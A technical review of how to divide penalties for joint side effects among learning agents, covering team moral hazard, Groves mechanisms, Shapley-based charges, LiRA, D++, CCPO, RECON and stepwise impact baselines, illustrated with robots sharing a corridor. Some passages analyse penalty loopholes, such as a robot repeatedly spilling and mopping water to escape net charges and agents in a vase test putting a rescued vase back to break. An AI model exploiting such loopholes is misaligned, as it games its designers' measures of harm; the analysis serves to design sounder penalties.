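Economists have studied this conflict in the theory of teams. The standard reference is Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), and Border's lecture notes, also titled *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), give a complete proof of its central result. A team produces an output that depends on everyone's effort. Effort is costly and can't be observed, so each member's pay can depend only on the team's output. The payments must also add up to that output. Under these conditions, no way of sharing the output makes the best level of effort an equilibrium.

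Suppose output falls slightly because one team member slacked off. Nobody knows who it was, so everyone's pay must fall by enough to have deterred that person. At the best level of effort, the effort a slacker saves is worth about as much as the output the team loses. With n members, total pay would therefore have to fall by about n times the lost output, but a balanced budget lets it fall only by the lost output.

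The equal split of harm among ten robots fails for this reason. Each robot needs to be penalized for all the harm it adds, but it is penalized for only a tenth. The theorem doesn't rule out the balanced rule for the corridor because the designer can see which robots are inside. If the designer could see only H, the penalties for robots inside and outside would have to depend on that same number, and the designer couldn't use the rule.

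Border shows that the problem disappears if the team may discard some of its money. For instance, each member can get a fixed sum if output reaches the best level and nothing otherwise, with the sums totalling less than the output. Risk aversion can also solve the problem. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that a balanced contract that punishes all but one member after a poor result can achieve the best outcome in a wider range of cases than any other balanced contract. This is unlikely to help with robots, since most reinforcement learners maximise average reward and so are indifferent to risk.

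The factored penalties have their own counterpart in economics, the payments in a Groves mechanism. *On Learnable Mechanism Design* (Parkes, 2004) notes that these payments have the same form as Wolpert and Tumer's factored utilities. In a Groves mechanism, people report what each possible decision is worth to them, and the mechanism picks the decision with the highest total. It then pays each person the total value everyone else reported for that decision, minus a term that the person's own report can't affect. Nobody can gain by lying, whatever the others report. The difference reward with "do nothing" as the alternative corresponds to the best-known version, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism.

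Groves and Loeb (1975), in *Incentives and public inputs*, worked on payments with this strong property. Such payments generally don't balance, though squared harm with three or more robots is an exception. There is little room to look for a different kind of payment, because Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, proved that only Groves payments work when the possible preferences form a smoothly connected set, such as a convex one. The derivation for the corridor assumed that a robot might have any task reward, but Holmström's theorem suggests that the conflict would remain even if the designer knew a little more about the rewards.

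### Adding up when the signal only has to be right on average

Policy-gradient learners need only a gradient-correct signal, which is a weaker requirement than a factored one. The Shapley value can meet this weaker requirement, depending on how its calculation treats the agents left out of each coalition.

In the corridor example, "missing" has meant "on the detour". Ben-Gal and Tong call this kind of rule *removal*, because it calculates what the other agents would do if the missing ones were deleted. The resulting Shapley value is generally biased. If ten robots each enter half the time, a robot that enters gets an average penalty of 5.5 but adds 10 to the harm. If its task is worth 8, training would push it to enter the corridor when it should stay out.

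Their alternative is *retention*, which keeps the missing agents and averages over what they would do under their current policies. It is as if all the robots chose their routes in secret, and the routes were then revealed one at a time in random order. Each robot's penalty is the change in expected harm when its own route is revealed. The expected harm just before robot i's route is revealed can't depend on its choice, so subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this holds for every order, so it also holds for the Shapley average.

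For ten robots that each enter half the time, the retention charge is ½(m + 5.5) in the corridor and −½(m + 5.5) on the detour. The gap between the two is m + 5.5, which has the correct average, 10, but is wrong in almost every individual case. With three others inside (m = 3), entering adds 7 to the harm, but the gap is 8.5. If the corridor is worth 8, entering would raise G by 1 but lower the robot's own signal by 0.5. Gradient-correctness at a single set of policies therefore doesn't guarantee that no robot can improve G alone once all of them have settled. The error shrinks as the other robots stop exploring. Once they follow fixed routes, the gap is exactly 2m + 1, the harm that entering adds.

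These charges add up to the harm minus the expected harm. With four robots inside, they total 16 − 27.5 = −11.5. The designer can make them total the actual harm by adding an equal share of the expected harm, 2.75, to every robot's charge. This share doesn't depend on the robot's route, so the gradient stays correct. Each robot inside then has a charge of 7, each robot outside has a charge of −2, and the total is 16.

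This construction works for any form of harm, including A and B and harm that needs every agent at once, where no factored penalty can add up to the total. In the corridor, it also gives a clearer signal than any factored penalty. Its learnability is 13.3, twice the best that subtraction can achieve, because averaging over the other robots' routes removes half of the variation in the robot's own effect.

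The drawback is having to know the expected harm for every group of revealed routes and update it as the policies change. Ben-Gal and Tong suggest training a network on ordinary data while hiding a random selection of the agents' outputs from it. With enough data and a flexible enough network, its predictions approach the averages that retention requires.

### Learned shares of a common penalty

Adding up has a different role when the designer sets a limit on harm instead of a price. A standard method charges every agent for the common cost at a rate λ, and raises λ while the cost is over the limit and lowers it while the cost is under. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, keep this common rate but learn how strongly each agent should feel it. In their method, LiRA, agent i receives

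its own reward − nλρ_i × (common cost),

where the shares ρ_i add up to 1. Only the shares add up. With equal shares, every agent pays the whole of λ times the cost, which is the shared penalty again.

In the motivating case, two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor, and one carries an urgent package. Either could give way, and the limit on collisions doesn't determine which. LiRA looks for the shares that give the highest total reward. It runs several short continuations of training from a saved copy of the agents, measures how the shares affect the total reward, adjusts the shares, and discards the continuations. In the main setting for one task, it discarded 16 learning updates for every 10 it kept.

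Cao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, including convexity, changing the shares can change the total reward while the cost stays exactly at its limit. Equal shares still give the highest total reward if the game is convex and each agent's reward depends only on its own behaviour. Each agent then cuts its cost until avoiding another unit would reduce its reward by λ. Since λ is the same for every agent, shifting some of the reduction from one agent to another wouldn't raise the total reward. Unequal shares can help if agents affect one another's rewards, as the delivery robots do, or if training hasn't found the best policies.

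They tested LiRA on four simulated tasks. The table gives averages over three training runs, or six for driving.

| Task | Agents | Total reward, equal shares | Total reward, LiRA | Cost, equal shares | Cost, LiRA | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building energy (thousands) | 3 | −16.87 | −14.51 | 28.44 | 28.73 | 28.76 |
| Inventory (millions) | 400 | −596.31 | −591.36 | 21.51 | 21.30 | 20.35 |
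| Harvesting | 7 | 42.73 | 50.27 | 33.24 | 36.82 | 68.00 |
| Driving | 4 | 49.72 | 64.26 | 1.017 | 0.890 | 1.00 |

LiRA had the highest average reward in every task, and also beat a method that gave each agent its own rate. But with so few runs, each gain over equal shares is about 1.0 to 1.3 standard errors, treating the runs as independent. The inventory system stayed over the limit shown in the table, but well within a second limit that the table omits. The harvesters were far below their limit, so LiRA mostly let them use more of their existing allowance.

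The building task suggests that some of the benefit comes from repairing poor training. Under equal shares, two of the three buildings were too cold for much of the test. LiRA gave these two buildings larger shares, 0.395 and 0.387, so they cooled less, which saved electricity and made them more comfortable. A building that had learned its own task well would have stopped overcooling without any penalty. The result also depended on LiRA's settings. When Cao and colleagues changed one setting at a time, the total reward was lower than with equal shares in three of the six variations.

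Learned shares don't make the signal clearer, because rescaling a penalty doesn't change its learnability. In the inventory task, each of the 400 agents still has to find its own effect in a cost that all of them produce. A designer who wants unequal burdens could instead apply the same shares to difference penalties, which would shift the burden in the same way and remove most of the noise from the other agents.

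## Charge for harm that no single agent could have prevented

Every agent's difference penalty can be zero even when the total harm is large. Suppose three robots are enough to block the corridor, and a blocked corridor causes harm of 100 however many robots are in it. Five robots are inside, and each gains 18 from being there, so G is 90 − 100 = −10. If three took the detour instead, G would be 36.

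If robot i alone had taken the detour, the other four would still have blocked the corridor and the harm would still have been 100. Robot i's difference penalty is therefore 100 − 100 = 0. The other four robots also have a penalty of 0, so every robot gains 18 and stays.

| Robots in the corridor (k) | Total harm | G | Difference penalty, each inside | Equal share, each inside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
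| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | −46 | 100 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 100 | −28 | 0 | 25 |
| 5 | 100 | −10 | 0 | 20 |

With three robots inside, any one could clear the corridor by leaving, so each receives a penalty of 100 and the penalties total 300. When a fourth robot enters, the total drops to 0. The three-robot case resembles an example in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), where two vehicles will crash if neither brakes. Either could have prevented the crash, so a difference penalty would penalize each for the full harm. With four or five robots inside, the harm is *overdetermined*, meaning it has more than enough causes. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan describe this as a difficult problem for theories that assign responsibility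 by asking what would have happened otherwise.

The difference penalty is still factored here. If one of the five robots leaves, the warehouse loses 18 in task value and the corridor stays blocked, so G falls from −10 to −28. The robot's own signal also falls by 18, so it is right to stay, given what the others are doing. Five robots in the corridor is a local optimum, which the robots can improve on only if at least three of them leave together. Any signal that is factored with respect to G must therefore favor staying for each robot. Increasing the weight on the penalty makes no difference, because each robot's penalty is zero.

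### While the robots are still exploring

The zeros in the table assume that the other robots' routes are fixed. During training, robot i will sometimes find exactly two others inside, and then entering costs it 100. If each of the four others enters with probability p, the expected charge for entering is

100 × 6p²(1 − p)²,

where 6 is the number of ways to choose which two are inside.

| Probability that each of the others enters | Expected charge for entering | Expected net gain from entering |
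| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | −19.5 |
| 0.7 | 26.5 | −8.5 |
| 0.8 | 15.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 4.9 | 13.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 17.9 |

Robots that start by choosing at random learn to avoid the corridor, which moves them towards the good outcomes, where two robots are inside and a third would be charged 100 for joining them. But if they start out entering more than about 78% of the time, entering is the better choice for each robot, so they enter even more often and the charge shrinks to zero. Robots that learned their tasks separately, before anybody measured the harm, are likely to start above that level.

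At p = 0.9, the true average effect of entering on the harm is 4.9, and every gradient-correct signal has that average. The retention version of the Shapley value is one of these signals, so it also leads robots to enter the corridor. Noise is therefore not the main problem, and reducing it would only make the robots learn to enter faster.

A heavier weight can help as long as the robots keep exploring. At p = 0.9, multiplying the penalty by 3.7 raises the expected charge to 18, and any larger multiplier deters the robots from entering. Once two robots are inside, the extra weight does no damage, because a third should stay out whether the penalty is 100 or 370. The method of Cao and colleagues, which raises a common rate while the harm is over its limit, could in principle find such a weight. But if the robots enter 99% of the time, the weight has to be about 306, and if they stop exploring,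 no weight is high enough.

Larger fleets make the charge rarer. With twenty robots that each enter half the time, exactly two of the other nineteen are inside on about one day in 3,000. On all other days, robot i's choice has no effect on the harm.

### Charge each robot for what a group could prevent

Splitting the harm equally among the robots inside gives them a reason to leave until only two remain. With five inside, each gets a penalty of 20 for a gain of 18, so one leaves. The penalty rises to 25 each and another leaves, then to 33.3 and a third leaves. The last two stay because they get no penalty, and no other robot joins them because its penalty would be 33.3. The equal share is also each robot's Shapley value under the removal rule.

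As in the earlier example of levelling-off harm, only an unfactored charge can get the robots to leave, because G falls from −10 to −28 with the first departure and to −46 with the second, before the third raises it. If training stops halfway, or if one of the three can't leave, the warehouse ends up worse off than before.

The result also depends on the number of robots. With six, each robot's charge would be 16.7, less than the 18 it gains, so all six would stay and G would be 8. Seven would also stay, for a G of 26. Both values are below the 36 that two robots can earn, so the equal split fails at six and seven. With eight or more, the combined task value exceeds the harm by more than 36, so the best outcome is for all of them to stay.

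The D++ method more directly estimates what several agents could achieve together. Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, designed it for tasks with the opposite problem, where a *success* needs several agents at once. In their simulations, a point of interest counted only if enough rovers, say three, observed it. A rover that reaches a point alone gets a difference reward of zero, because the team's score is the same with or without that rover. Learning then depends on enough rovers finding the same point at the same time by chance.

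D++ instead calculates what the team would score if n copies of the rover were there as well:

D++(i, n) = [G(with n extra copies of i) − G] ÷ n

The procedure tries larger values of n until the result is no longer zero. It also calculates the ordinary difference reward, and the rover learns from whichever is higher. A lone rover at a point that needs three observers gets a positive reward with n = 2, which Rahmattalabi and colleagues call a "stepping stone". In tests with 12 rovers, 10 points, and three or six required observers, rovers trained with D++ did better than those trained with either the team score or the difference reward.

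Adding copies gives the wrong charges when the objective is to reduce harm. With five robots already in the corridor, adding more changes nothing, so the charge is still zero. With one robot inside, two copies would block the corridor, so that robot is charged 100 ÷ 2 = 50 for harm that hasn't happened. The robot then leaves, the corridor stays empty, and G is 0.

For harm, a designer should *remove* robots instead. With k robots inside, the charge for a group of n is

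[H(k) − H(k − n)] ÷ n,

and each robot inside pays the largest value over all n. If five are inside, removing one or two does nothing, removing three gives 33.3, removing four gives 25 and removing all five gives 20, so each robot pays 33.3. As robots leave, the charge rises to 50 and then 100, and it disappears when two are left.

This version of the charge also works for six and seven robots. The charge per robot is 25 with six robots and 20 with seven, so robots leave in both cases. With eight it is 16.7, so they stay, as they should. In general, the charge exceeds 18 exactly when some group of the robots inside could raise G by leaving together. The charge matches a measure of responsibility from the study of causation, the field that Lagnado and colleagues draw on. An agent's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the agent's own choice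 would matter. In a corridor with five robots, two others would have to leave first, so each robot's responsibility is one third.

The guarantee depends on the robots having equal task values. Suppose three of the five robots carry urgent loads worth 150 each, and the other two still gain 18 each. The best result is for all five to stay, with a G of 386. But the two ordinary robots would be charged 33.3 and then 50, so they leave. The urgent robots stay even when charged 100, so the corridor remains blocked, and G falls to 350 because the ordinary robots lose their combined gain of 36. Under the difference penalty, the ordinary robots would have stayed.

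Copies also work badly when the agents differ. If only large shelves block the corridor, removing several copies of a robot with a small shelf doesn't change the harm. The 2016 experiments included mixed teams of nine rovers, and D++ still did best. But Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, found that rovers of different types failed to coordinate when D++ gave each one copies of itself. They had each rover learn from experience which types made useful partners. This did over 40% better than choosing partner types at random, and kept working with up to 15 types.

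Computation is another limitation. With identical robots, a designer needs one harm calculation for each group size. With 25 different robots, a given robot belongs to 276 groups of three, and there are more than a million groups of eight in total. Rustagi and Saisubramanian consider D++ too computationally demanding for problems with a few hundred agents. The designer also needs a formula or simulation that gives the harm for combinations that never occurred.

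### Redundant agents in language-model teams

Language models often produce the same output, so overdetermination is common in teams of them. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (CCPO) measures an agent's contribution by removing it. In one test, three agents answer a question and vote. The trainer removes one vote, recounts the rest and credits the agent with the difference. This takes almost no extra compute because the models don't have to generate new text.

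If all three agents give the right answer, removing any one of them doesn't change the result, so each gets zero credit. CCPO does this on purpose, because a shared reward also reinforces agents that contribute nothing. Zero credit does little damage when the team succeeds, since no agent needs to change. But the agents also get zero credit when all three give the same wrong answer, so if that answer were harmful, none of them would learn from that run to avoid it.

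One version of the method multiplies the team's signal by each agent's share of the positive contributions, counting negative ones as zero. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, no agent can make a positive contribution to a failed run. Every share is then zero, so the agents learn nothing from failures, even when one agent's vote decided the result. This version would therefore be useless for penalizing harm. The other version keeps negative contributions, but an agent that is redundant in every attempt at a question still gets no signal from that question.

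CCPO still improved task performance slightly. Three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 45.0% of a set of logic questions correctly after training with CCPO, compared with 43.5% after training on the shared reward. In a second test, one agent reasoned about a maths problem and another solved it. The first earned credit only when its reasoning changed the outcome. After training, deleting that reasoning lowered accuracy from 61.0% to 56.4% with the smallest model, but only from 77.6% to 76.0% with a larger one, so the larger model's first agent was redundant on most problems.

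*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a case in which three agents answered a medical question and none clearly opposed cannabinoid patches, an omission for which the marking scheme deducted 9 points. Every possible group of the agents, including each agent alone, triggered the deduction, so removing any one agent wouldn't have helped. The Shapley value would charge each agent 3 points. The paper's own method, which infers responsibility from the text of the answers, attributed the deduction to agent B alone. A trainer who relied on that method would have corrected B and left the other two unchanged.

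Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, proved the general point for an agent's stored memories. If either of two bad memories is enough to ruin an answer, removing one has no effect, while the Shapley value assigns each of them half the damage. MeClear estimates these values by sampling and ranks the memories from most to least harmful. It then hides the first, then the first two, and so on, checking each time whether the answer recovers. With 25 suspects, it checks 26 combinations instead of more than 33 million. In tests with planted harmful memories, it restored 82.3% of the failed tasks, 25.5 percentage points more than removing memories one at a time.

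A designer could use the same search to find a group of robots that would clear the corridor if they left together. Memories are easier to handle because the system can hide them itself, but robots have to choose to leave, and the first one to go loses 18 before anything improves.

### RECON: blame for joint side effects

Rustagi and Saisubramanian ran the closest direct test of these ideas on side effects. Their method, RECON (Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors), has four steps:

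1. Each robot works out the best policy for its own task and ignores side effects.
2. A central monitor rates the harm those policies cause together.
3. If the harm is above a set tolerance, the central system divides it into a penalty for each robot.
4. Each robot plans again, ranking its task above the penalty.

The third step compares the actual situation with alternatives that change only what the robot controls and what matters for the harm. For a blocked corridor, that is the size of the shelf it carries. The alternatives leave its location alone, and they must be situations the robots could actually reach. Let H_best,i be the lowest harm among robot i's alternatives, and H_max the highest harm possible in any situation. Each robot first gets a score

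b_i = ½ (H_max + ε + H − H_best,i),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Its penalty is then its share of the scores, multiplied by the harm:

p_i = H × b_i ÷ (sum of all robots' scores)

The penalties add up to H, so RECON is a share-based penalty. H − H_best,i is the harm that robot i could have prevented alone. Rustagi and Saisubramanian add H_max to this difference and halve the result so that no score is negative or too large.

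This rescaling also penalizes robots that could not have prevented any harm. Such a robot gets a score of about ½H_max, while a robot that could have prevented the greatest possible harm gets about H_max, so the first gets at least half the blame of the second. Suppose three of the five robots block the corridor and the other two are on the detour. Each robot in the corridor could have prevented harm of 100 by carrying no shelf, and its penalty is 25. The two on the detour could not have prevented any of it, but they are still penalized 12.5 each.

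The gap is narrower still when harm levels off as more robots enter the corridor. Suppose ten of 25 robots are in the corridor and the harm is log(k + 1), which has a maximum of 3.26. A robot in the corridor could have reduced the harm by 0.095. RECON charges it 0.098 and charges a robot on the detour 0.095. This ranks the two correctly, but the robot on the detour is charged 97% as much as the one in the corridor.

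The same rescaling keeps RECON's penalties from dropping to zero when harm is overdetermined. With all five robots in the blocked corridor, none could have prevented any harm alone, so their scores are equal and each receives a penalty of 20, the same equal share that led the robots out. This result comes entirely from the constant, because the formula has no term for what a group could have done.

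### RECON and the two criteria

Rustagi and Saisubramanian calculate the blame under the robots' original policies and attach it to each robot's own state, such as its position and the shelf it carries. If the corridor was blocked when a robot carried a large shelf through it, that robot receives a fixed penalty for carrying a large shelf there from then on. The robot can learn this penalty because it doesn't depend on what the others do next.

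For the same reason, it tracks total harm only near the original policies. In the five-robot example, every robot gets a penalty of 20 in the corridor and none on the detour. If the detour is good enough for their tasks, all five replan and leave. The corridor is then empty and G is 0, but each robot would still get the old penalty for entering, so none of them goes back. Rustagi and Saisubramanian note the converse problem, that the new policies can cause harm in situations for which nobody calculated blame.

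RECON has two ways to handle this. The first is to let only some of the robots replan, starting with those that have the most blame. If three of the five replan, two remain and G is 36, but if only two replan, three remain and G is −46. RECON therefore has a central process that can move several robots at once, which the factored penalties lack, but somebody has to choose the right number. The second is to train a model that predicts the penalty for new situations. In the warehouse, the model's inputs are the shelf's size, the shelf's status and whether the robot is in a narrow corridor, but not the number of other robots there, so it can't distinguish a blocked corridor from an empty one.

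Repeating the whole procedure after each round of planning would keep the blame up to date. Rustagi and Saisubramanian decided against this because it takes a lot of computation and a new round doesn't always improve on the previous one.

### The simulations

They tested RECON in three simulated settings, with five layouts for each:

| Setting | Task | Joint harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seabed | Underwater robots collect chemical samples | Several robots carry samples close to coral |
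| Kitchen | Robots cook soup, and a fifth of them clean | Food passes too close to bins |
| Warehouse | Robots fetch shelves and return them | Several robots carry shelves through one corridor |

Each robot earned 100 for finishing its task and lost 1 for each step. The harm levelled off with the number of robots involved:

H = sum over features of β × log(αN + 1)

Here N is the number of robots with a given feature, such as a large shelf in the corridor, β sets how serious that feature is, and α sets how quickly the harm rises.

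With 25 robots, harm in the seabed and warehouse settings fell mostly as the first half of the robots replanned, then levelled off. In the kitchen, it fell steadily as more robots replanned. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore let half the robots replan in later tests with 10 to 100 robots, and the versions with a prediction model caused the least harm. They also report that letting every robot replan reduced the harm by over 60% more, which is hard to reconcile with the levelling off. Computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots.

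None of these settings reduced a robot's charge to zero. When harm is logarithmic, removing one robot always lowers it a little. Because the robots rank their objectives, a charge of 0.095 works as well as a charge of 95 for choosing between two routes that are equally good for the task. An all-or-nothing harm would have been a harder test, because removing one robot can leave it unchanged.

### The "difference reward" in the comparison

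One of the methods that RECON beat was a difference reward. In the kitchen and the warehouse, robots that used it did no better than robots that ignored side effects. This looks like strong evidence against difference penalties, but the baseline isn't the standard one. Rustagi and Saisubramanian subtract the *largest* harm among the robot's alternatives:

p_i = H − H_worst,i

Subtracting the largest value makes the charge smaller, although they say they chose it to make the blame more aggressive. A robot already doing the worst thing it could do is charged nothing, or only the margin over the next-worst option if the comparison leaves out its current behaviour. A robot doing better than its worst gets a credit.

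Such a penalty could still work. It is factored, because the worst harm robot i could cause depends only on the other robots, and with squared harm this subtraction gave as clear a signal as the usual one. But the robot has to know that the detour would earn it credit. RECON sets all penalties to zero at the start and fills them in from the original policies. If the baseline does the same, a robot that has always used the corridor has a penalty of zero there, because the corridor is its worst option, and a penalty of zero on the detour, because it has never been there. It then has no reason to switch, which would explain why the baseline did no better than ignoring side effects in two of the three settings.

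With the usual subtraction, the same robot would have received a positive penalty in the corridor and zero on the detour. RECON's formula has that advantage because it compares the actual harm with the robot's best alternative. The simulations therefore don't show how much of RECON's lead came from dividing the harm into shares and how much came from this comparison.

The same caution applies to the trial with two real robots, which carried boxes through an indoor space with marked areas.

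| Method | Share of time in harmful states |
| --- | --- |
| No penalty | 40.3% |
| Modified difference reward | 38.9% |
| RECON with a prediction model | 10.3% |

The large fall from 40.3% to 10.3% shows that RECON can change what physical robots do. But the winning version had a model that predicted penalties for new situations, which the modified difference reward lacked. The harm was also easy to handle. Rustagi and Saisubramanian applied the penalty whenever one or both robots carried a box over a marked area, so one robot could cause harm alone and could avoid causing it by going around. A fixed penalty for each marked area, which is roughly what the prediction model learns, suits that kind of harm well, but neither robot could have learned from it whether the other was already in the way.

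## Charge for harm that unfolds over time or through others' reactions

In the corridor example, the robots each pick a route once, all at the same time, and the harm follows immediately. A robot can't change D, the harm that the designer subtracts. In a longer task, a robot's first action changes the situation in which it takes its second, and people and other robots react to what it does. The penalty is still H − D, and it is still factored if D doesn't depend on anything the robot did. But two common shortcuts for calculating D make it depend on what the robot did.

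### Comparing each step with doing nothing

Suppose a task lasts ten steps, and a puddle does 1 unit of harm in every step it is on the floor. A robot spills water in the first step and leaves it there, so the total harm is 10. If the robot had stayed at its dock throughout, there would have been no puddle, so a penalty that compares the two whole episodes is 10.

The first shortcut compares one step at a time. After each action, the designer takes the current harm and subtracts the harm there would be if the robot had done nothing in that step. In the first step, the puddle is there only because the robot spilled the water, so the charge is 1. In every later step, the puddle would be there even if the robot did nothing, so the charge is 0 and the total stays at 1, even though the total harm is 10.

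If the robot mops up in the second step, it gets the 1 back, because doing nothing would have left the puddle there. Its net charge is then 0, although the puddle did harm of 1, and the robot can spill and mop again. Suppose that carrying water in an open bucket saves the robot 0.5 each time but always causes a spill. Five rounds of spilling and mopping earn it 2.5 with a net charge of 0, while the harm is 5 and G is −2.5.

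The algebra shows what went wrong. Let h_t be the harm in step t. A puddle stays until the robot mops it up, so the harm after doing nothing in step t equals the harm in the step before. The charges add up to

(h_1 − h_0) + (h_2 − h_1) + … + (h_10 − h_9) = h_10 − h_0.

The intermediate terms cancel, so the robot is penalized only for the difference between the harm at the last step and the harm at the start. If the penalty is written as H − D, then D is h_0 + h_1 + … + h_9, which the robot itself raises whenever it leaves a puddle.

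A delay makes the shortcut worse. If the robot leaves a bucket where it will fall over one step later, the robot receives no penalty. No harm has happened yet when it acts, and by the time the water spills, doing nothing would lead to the same puddle. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a stepwise baseline doesn't penalize an agent for side effects that would also occur if it did nothing.

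Comparing whole episodes makes the penalty factored again. D is then the harm in an episode in which the robot stays at its dock from the first step. That harm depends only on the starting state, chance and everyone else's behaviour, so the robot's actual actions don't affect it. With this baseline, some agents in the earlier vase test, which were penalised for change of any kind, put the rescued vase back on the belt to break. A penalty on harm gives no such incentive, since breaking the vase raises H.

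The whole-episode comparison needs more computation. With 50 robots, it takes 50 extra simulated episodes, each containing the other 49 robots, and the simulation must predict how people would have behaved. The charge is also noisier if each robot receives a single one at the end. Suppose one action adds 1 to the harm, and unrelated differences between the two episodes add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each step. Over 100 steps, the total noise has a standard deviation of 10. The robot then needs about 100 times as many tries to detect the effect of that action as it would if it saw the charge for the relevant step alone.

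### Looking ahead from each step

A partial remedy keeps the step-by-step comparison but also counts future harm. After each action, the designer simulates two futures, called inaction rollouts. One starts with the action and the other with inaction, and the robot does nothing after that first step in either. The charge is the difference in harm between them, which depends on how far ahead the simulations run. The table gives the total charge for four kinds of behaviour. A whole-episode comparison would charge the total harm in each case.

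| What the robot does | Total harm | Current step only | Three steps | To the end of the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spills in step 1 and leaves the puddle | 10 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Spills in step 1 and mops up in step 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Spills and mops up five times | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Leaves a bucket in step 1 that falls in step 2 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 9 |

With a three-step window, a spill adds 3 to the penalty and mopping it up subtracts 3, so spilling and mopping up still carries no net penalty until the window reaches the end of the task. A longer window increases both amounts equally.

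Looking ahead to the end removes the flaw. Let V_t be the harm that would follow step t if the robot did nothing more. The charge in step t is h_t + V_t − V_(t−1), and over ten steps these add up to

H + V_10 − V_0 = H − V_0,

because no harm remains after the last step. V_0 is the harm if the robot had done nothing from the start, so the total is exactly the whole-episode difference penalty.

The sum works only if the designer allows negative charges. Clipping them to zero at each step would charge the robot 10 for the spill and give it no credit for mopping up, as with the fallen crate. To avoid this, Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the baseline from the start of the task, even when rollouts are available.

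A simulated future in which the robot freezes can also be strange. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can jump in the simulation but can't plan its landing. Similarly, a robot that steps into a corridor and leaves one step later might be charged 10, as if it would stand there until the end, and then credited 9 when it leaves. The total of 1 is right, but the charge and the credit are each much larger than the harm. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead of a freeze. *Low impact agency* (2023) defends a limited window, arguing that some tasks need a temporary change, which the agent should then have a reason to undo.

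The cancellation that ruins the one-step penalty is harmless in potential-based reward shaping, because the designer adds the canceling term to the real harm instead of replacing the harm with it. The designer assigns each state a potential Φ and adds γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to each reward, where γ is the learner's discount on later rewards. If the final potential is zero, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(starting state), which the agent can't change.

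*Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) combines reward shaping with difference rewards in two ways. In the first, CaP, agents learn from the full system reward with shaping, and the potential is how well the system would do without the agent. This keeps the Nash equilibria of the system reward, even though the potential depends on a state that the agent has helped to create. The second, DRiP, adds a hand-written potential to the difference reward. It preserves the joint policies that agents could have learned from the difference reward, including any flaws in those policies. Devlin and colleagues note that there must be tasks in which difference rewards change the equilibria, and they recommend CaP when it matters that the equilibria stay the same.

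CaP beat the plain system reward in both test problems, and DRiP did better than CaP. In one problem, 100 agents spread themselves over five sections of a beach, and DRiP converged up to 23.8 times as fast as the difference reward alone. But the hand-written potential directed each agent to a particular section, so the designer had already solved much of the problem. In the other, four agents looked for points of interest on a large grid, and the potential only encouraged them to leave the centre. DRiP's final result there was 196% better than the difference reward's, but the difference reward had done worse than rewarding each agent for its own observations.

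### Removing a robot but keeping everyone's reactions

The second shortcut uses a record of what happened. Suppose a person sees a robot approaching and takes a longer route to avoid it, which counts as a harm of 5. The designer deletes the robot from the record and calculates the harm in what remains. The person still takes the longer route in the edited record, so the harm is still 5 and the robot's charge is 5 − 5 = 0. If the robot had kept its distance, there would have been no harm in either record and the charge would also have been 0, so the robot has no reason to keep its distance. The same happens with the puddle if the designer deletes the robot but leaves the water on the floor.

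The designer could simulate where the person would have gone, but that requires a good model of people. Wolpert and Tumer proposed a method that doesn't need one. An agent's *effect set* contains everything in the record that would change if the agent had started differently. Here that includes the robot's path and the person's path. The designer replaces everything in the set with fixed values, then subtracts the harm in the resulting record from the total harm.

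The fixed values don't have to be realistic. The designer could remove the person, so that D is 0 and the robot's penalty is 5 for approaching and 0 for keeping away. Or the designer could always send the person the long way round, so that D is 5 and the penalty is 0 for approaching and −5 for keeping away. In both cases, the penalty for approaching is 5 higher. The shortcut fails because it uses the person's recorded path, which the robot has already influenced.

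Wolpert and Tumer proved that a signal is factored if it replaces the whole effect set or any larger set. Everything left in the edited record is beyond the agent's influence, so D can't depend on what the agent did. The proof holds even if the edited record is physically impossible. A designer needs only the actual record, the harm function and a list of what the agent could have influenced.

That list can get long, which makes the signal harder to learn from, because subtraction removes the noise only from things outside the effect set. Suppose harm is the sum of the delays of 100 people, and each person's delay from other causes has a standard deviation of 5. A robot delays one of them by 5. If only that person is in its effect set, the learnability is 1. With four people in the set it is 0.5, and with all 100 it is 0.1. In the last case D is a constant, so the robot's penalty differs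 from the shared penalty only by a fixed amount. Effect sets also grow with time, because a person who arrives late may delay a colleague, who then delays somebody else.

A designer can shorten the list by leaving out anything that has no effect on the harm. Wolpert and Tumer also allow a *guessed* effect set that covers only the most important influences. In a simulated data network, they deliberately used the second shortcut by leaving each router's effects on other routers out of its guessed set. The network carried significantly more traffic than one whose routers always knew the shortest paths, even though its own routers had imperfect information. Such a guess is reasonable when an agent mostly influences its own future. It would be a bad guess in the case of the person and the robot, because all the harm comes from the person's reaction.

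### Avoiding a second run

Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, split a whole-episode difference into a reward for each step. Their agents moved around a grid and collected tokens, which then disappeared. In one example, an agent takes a token worth 10 just before another agent would have reached it. It receives 10, and then −10 in the next step, when the other agent would have collected the token. The total is 0 because the team would have had that token anyway. The agent does better by fetching a different token worth 5, which raises the team's total from 10 to 15.

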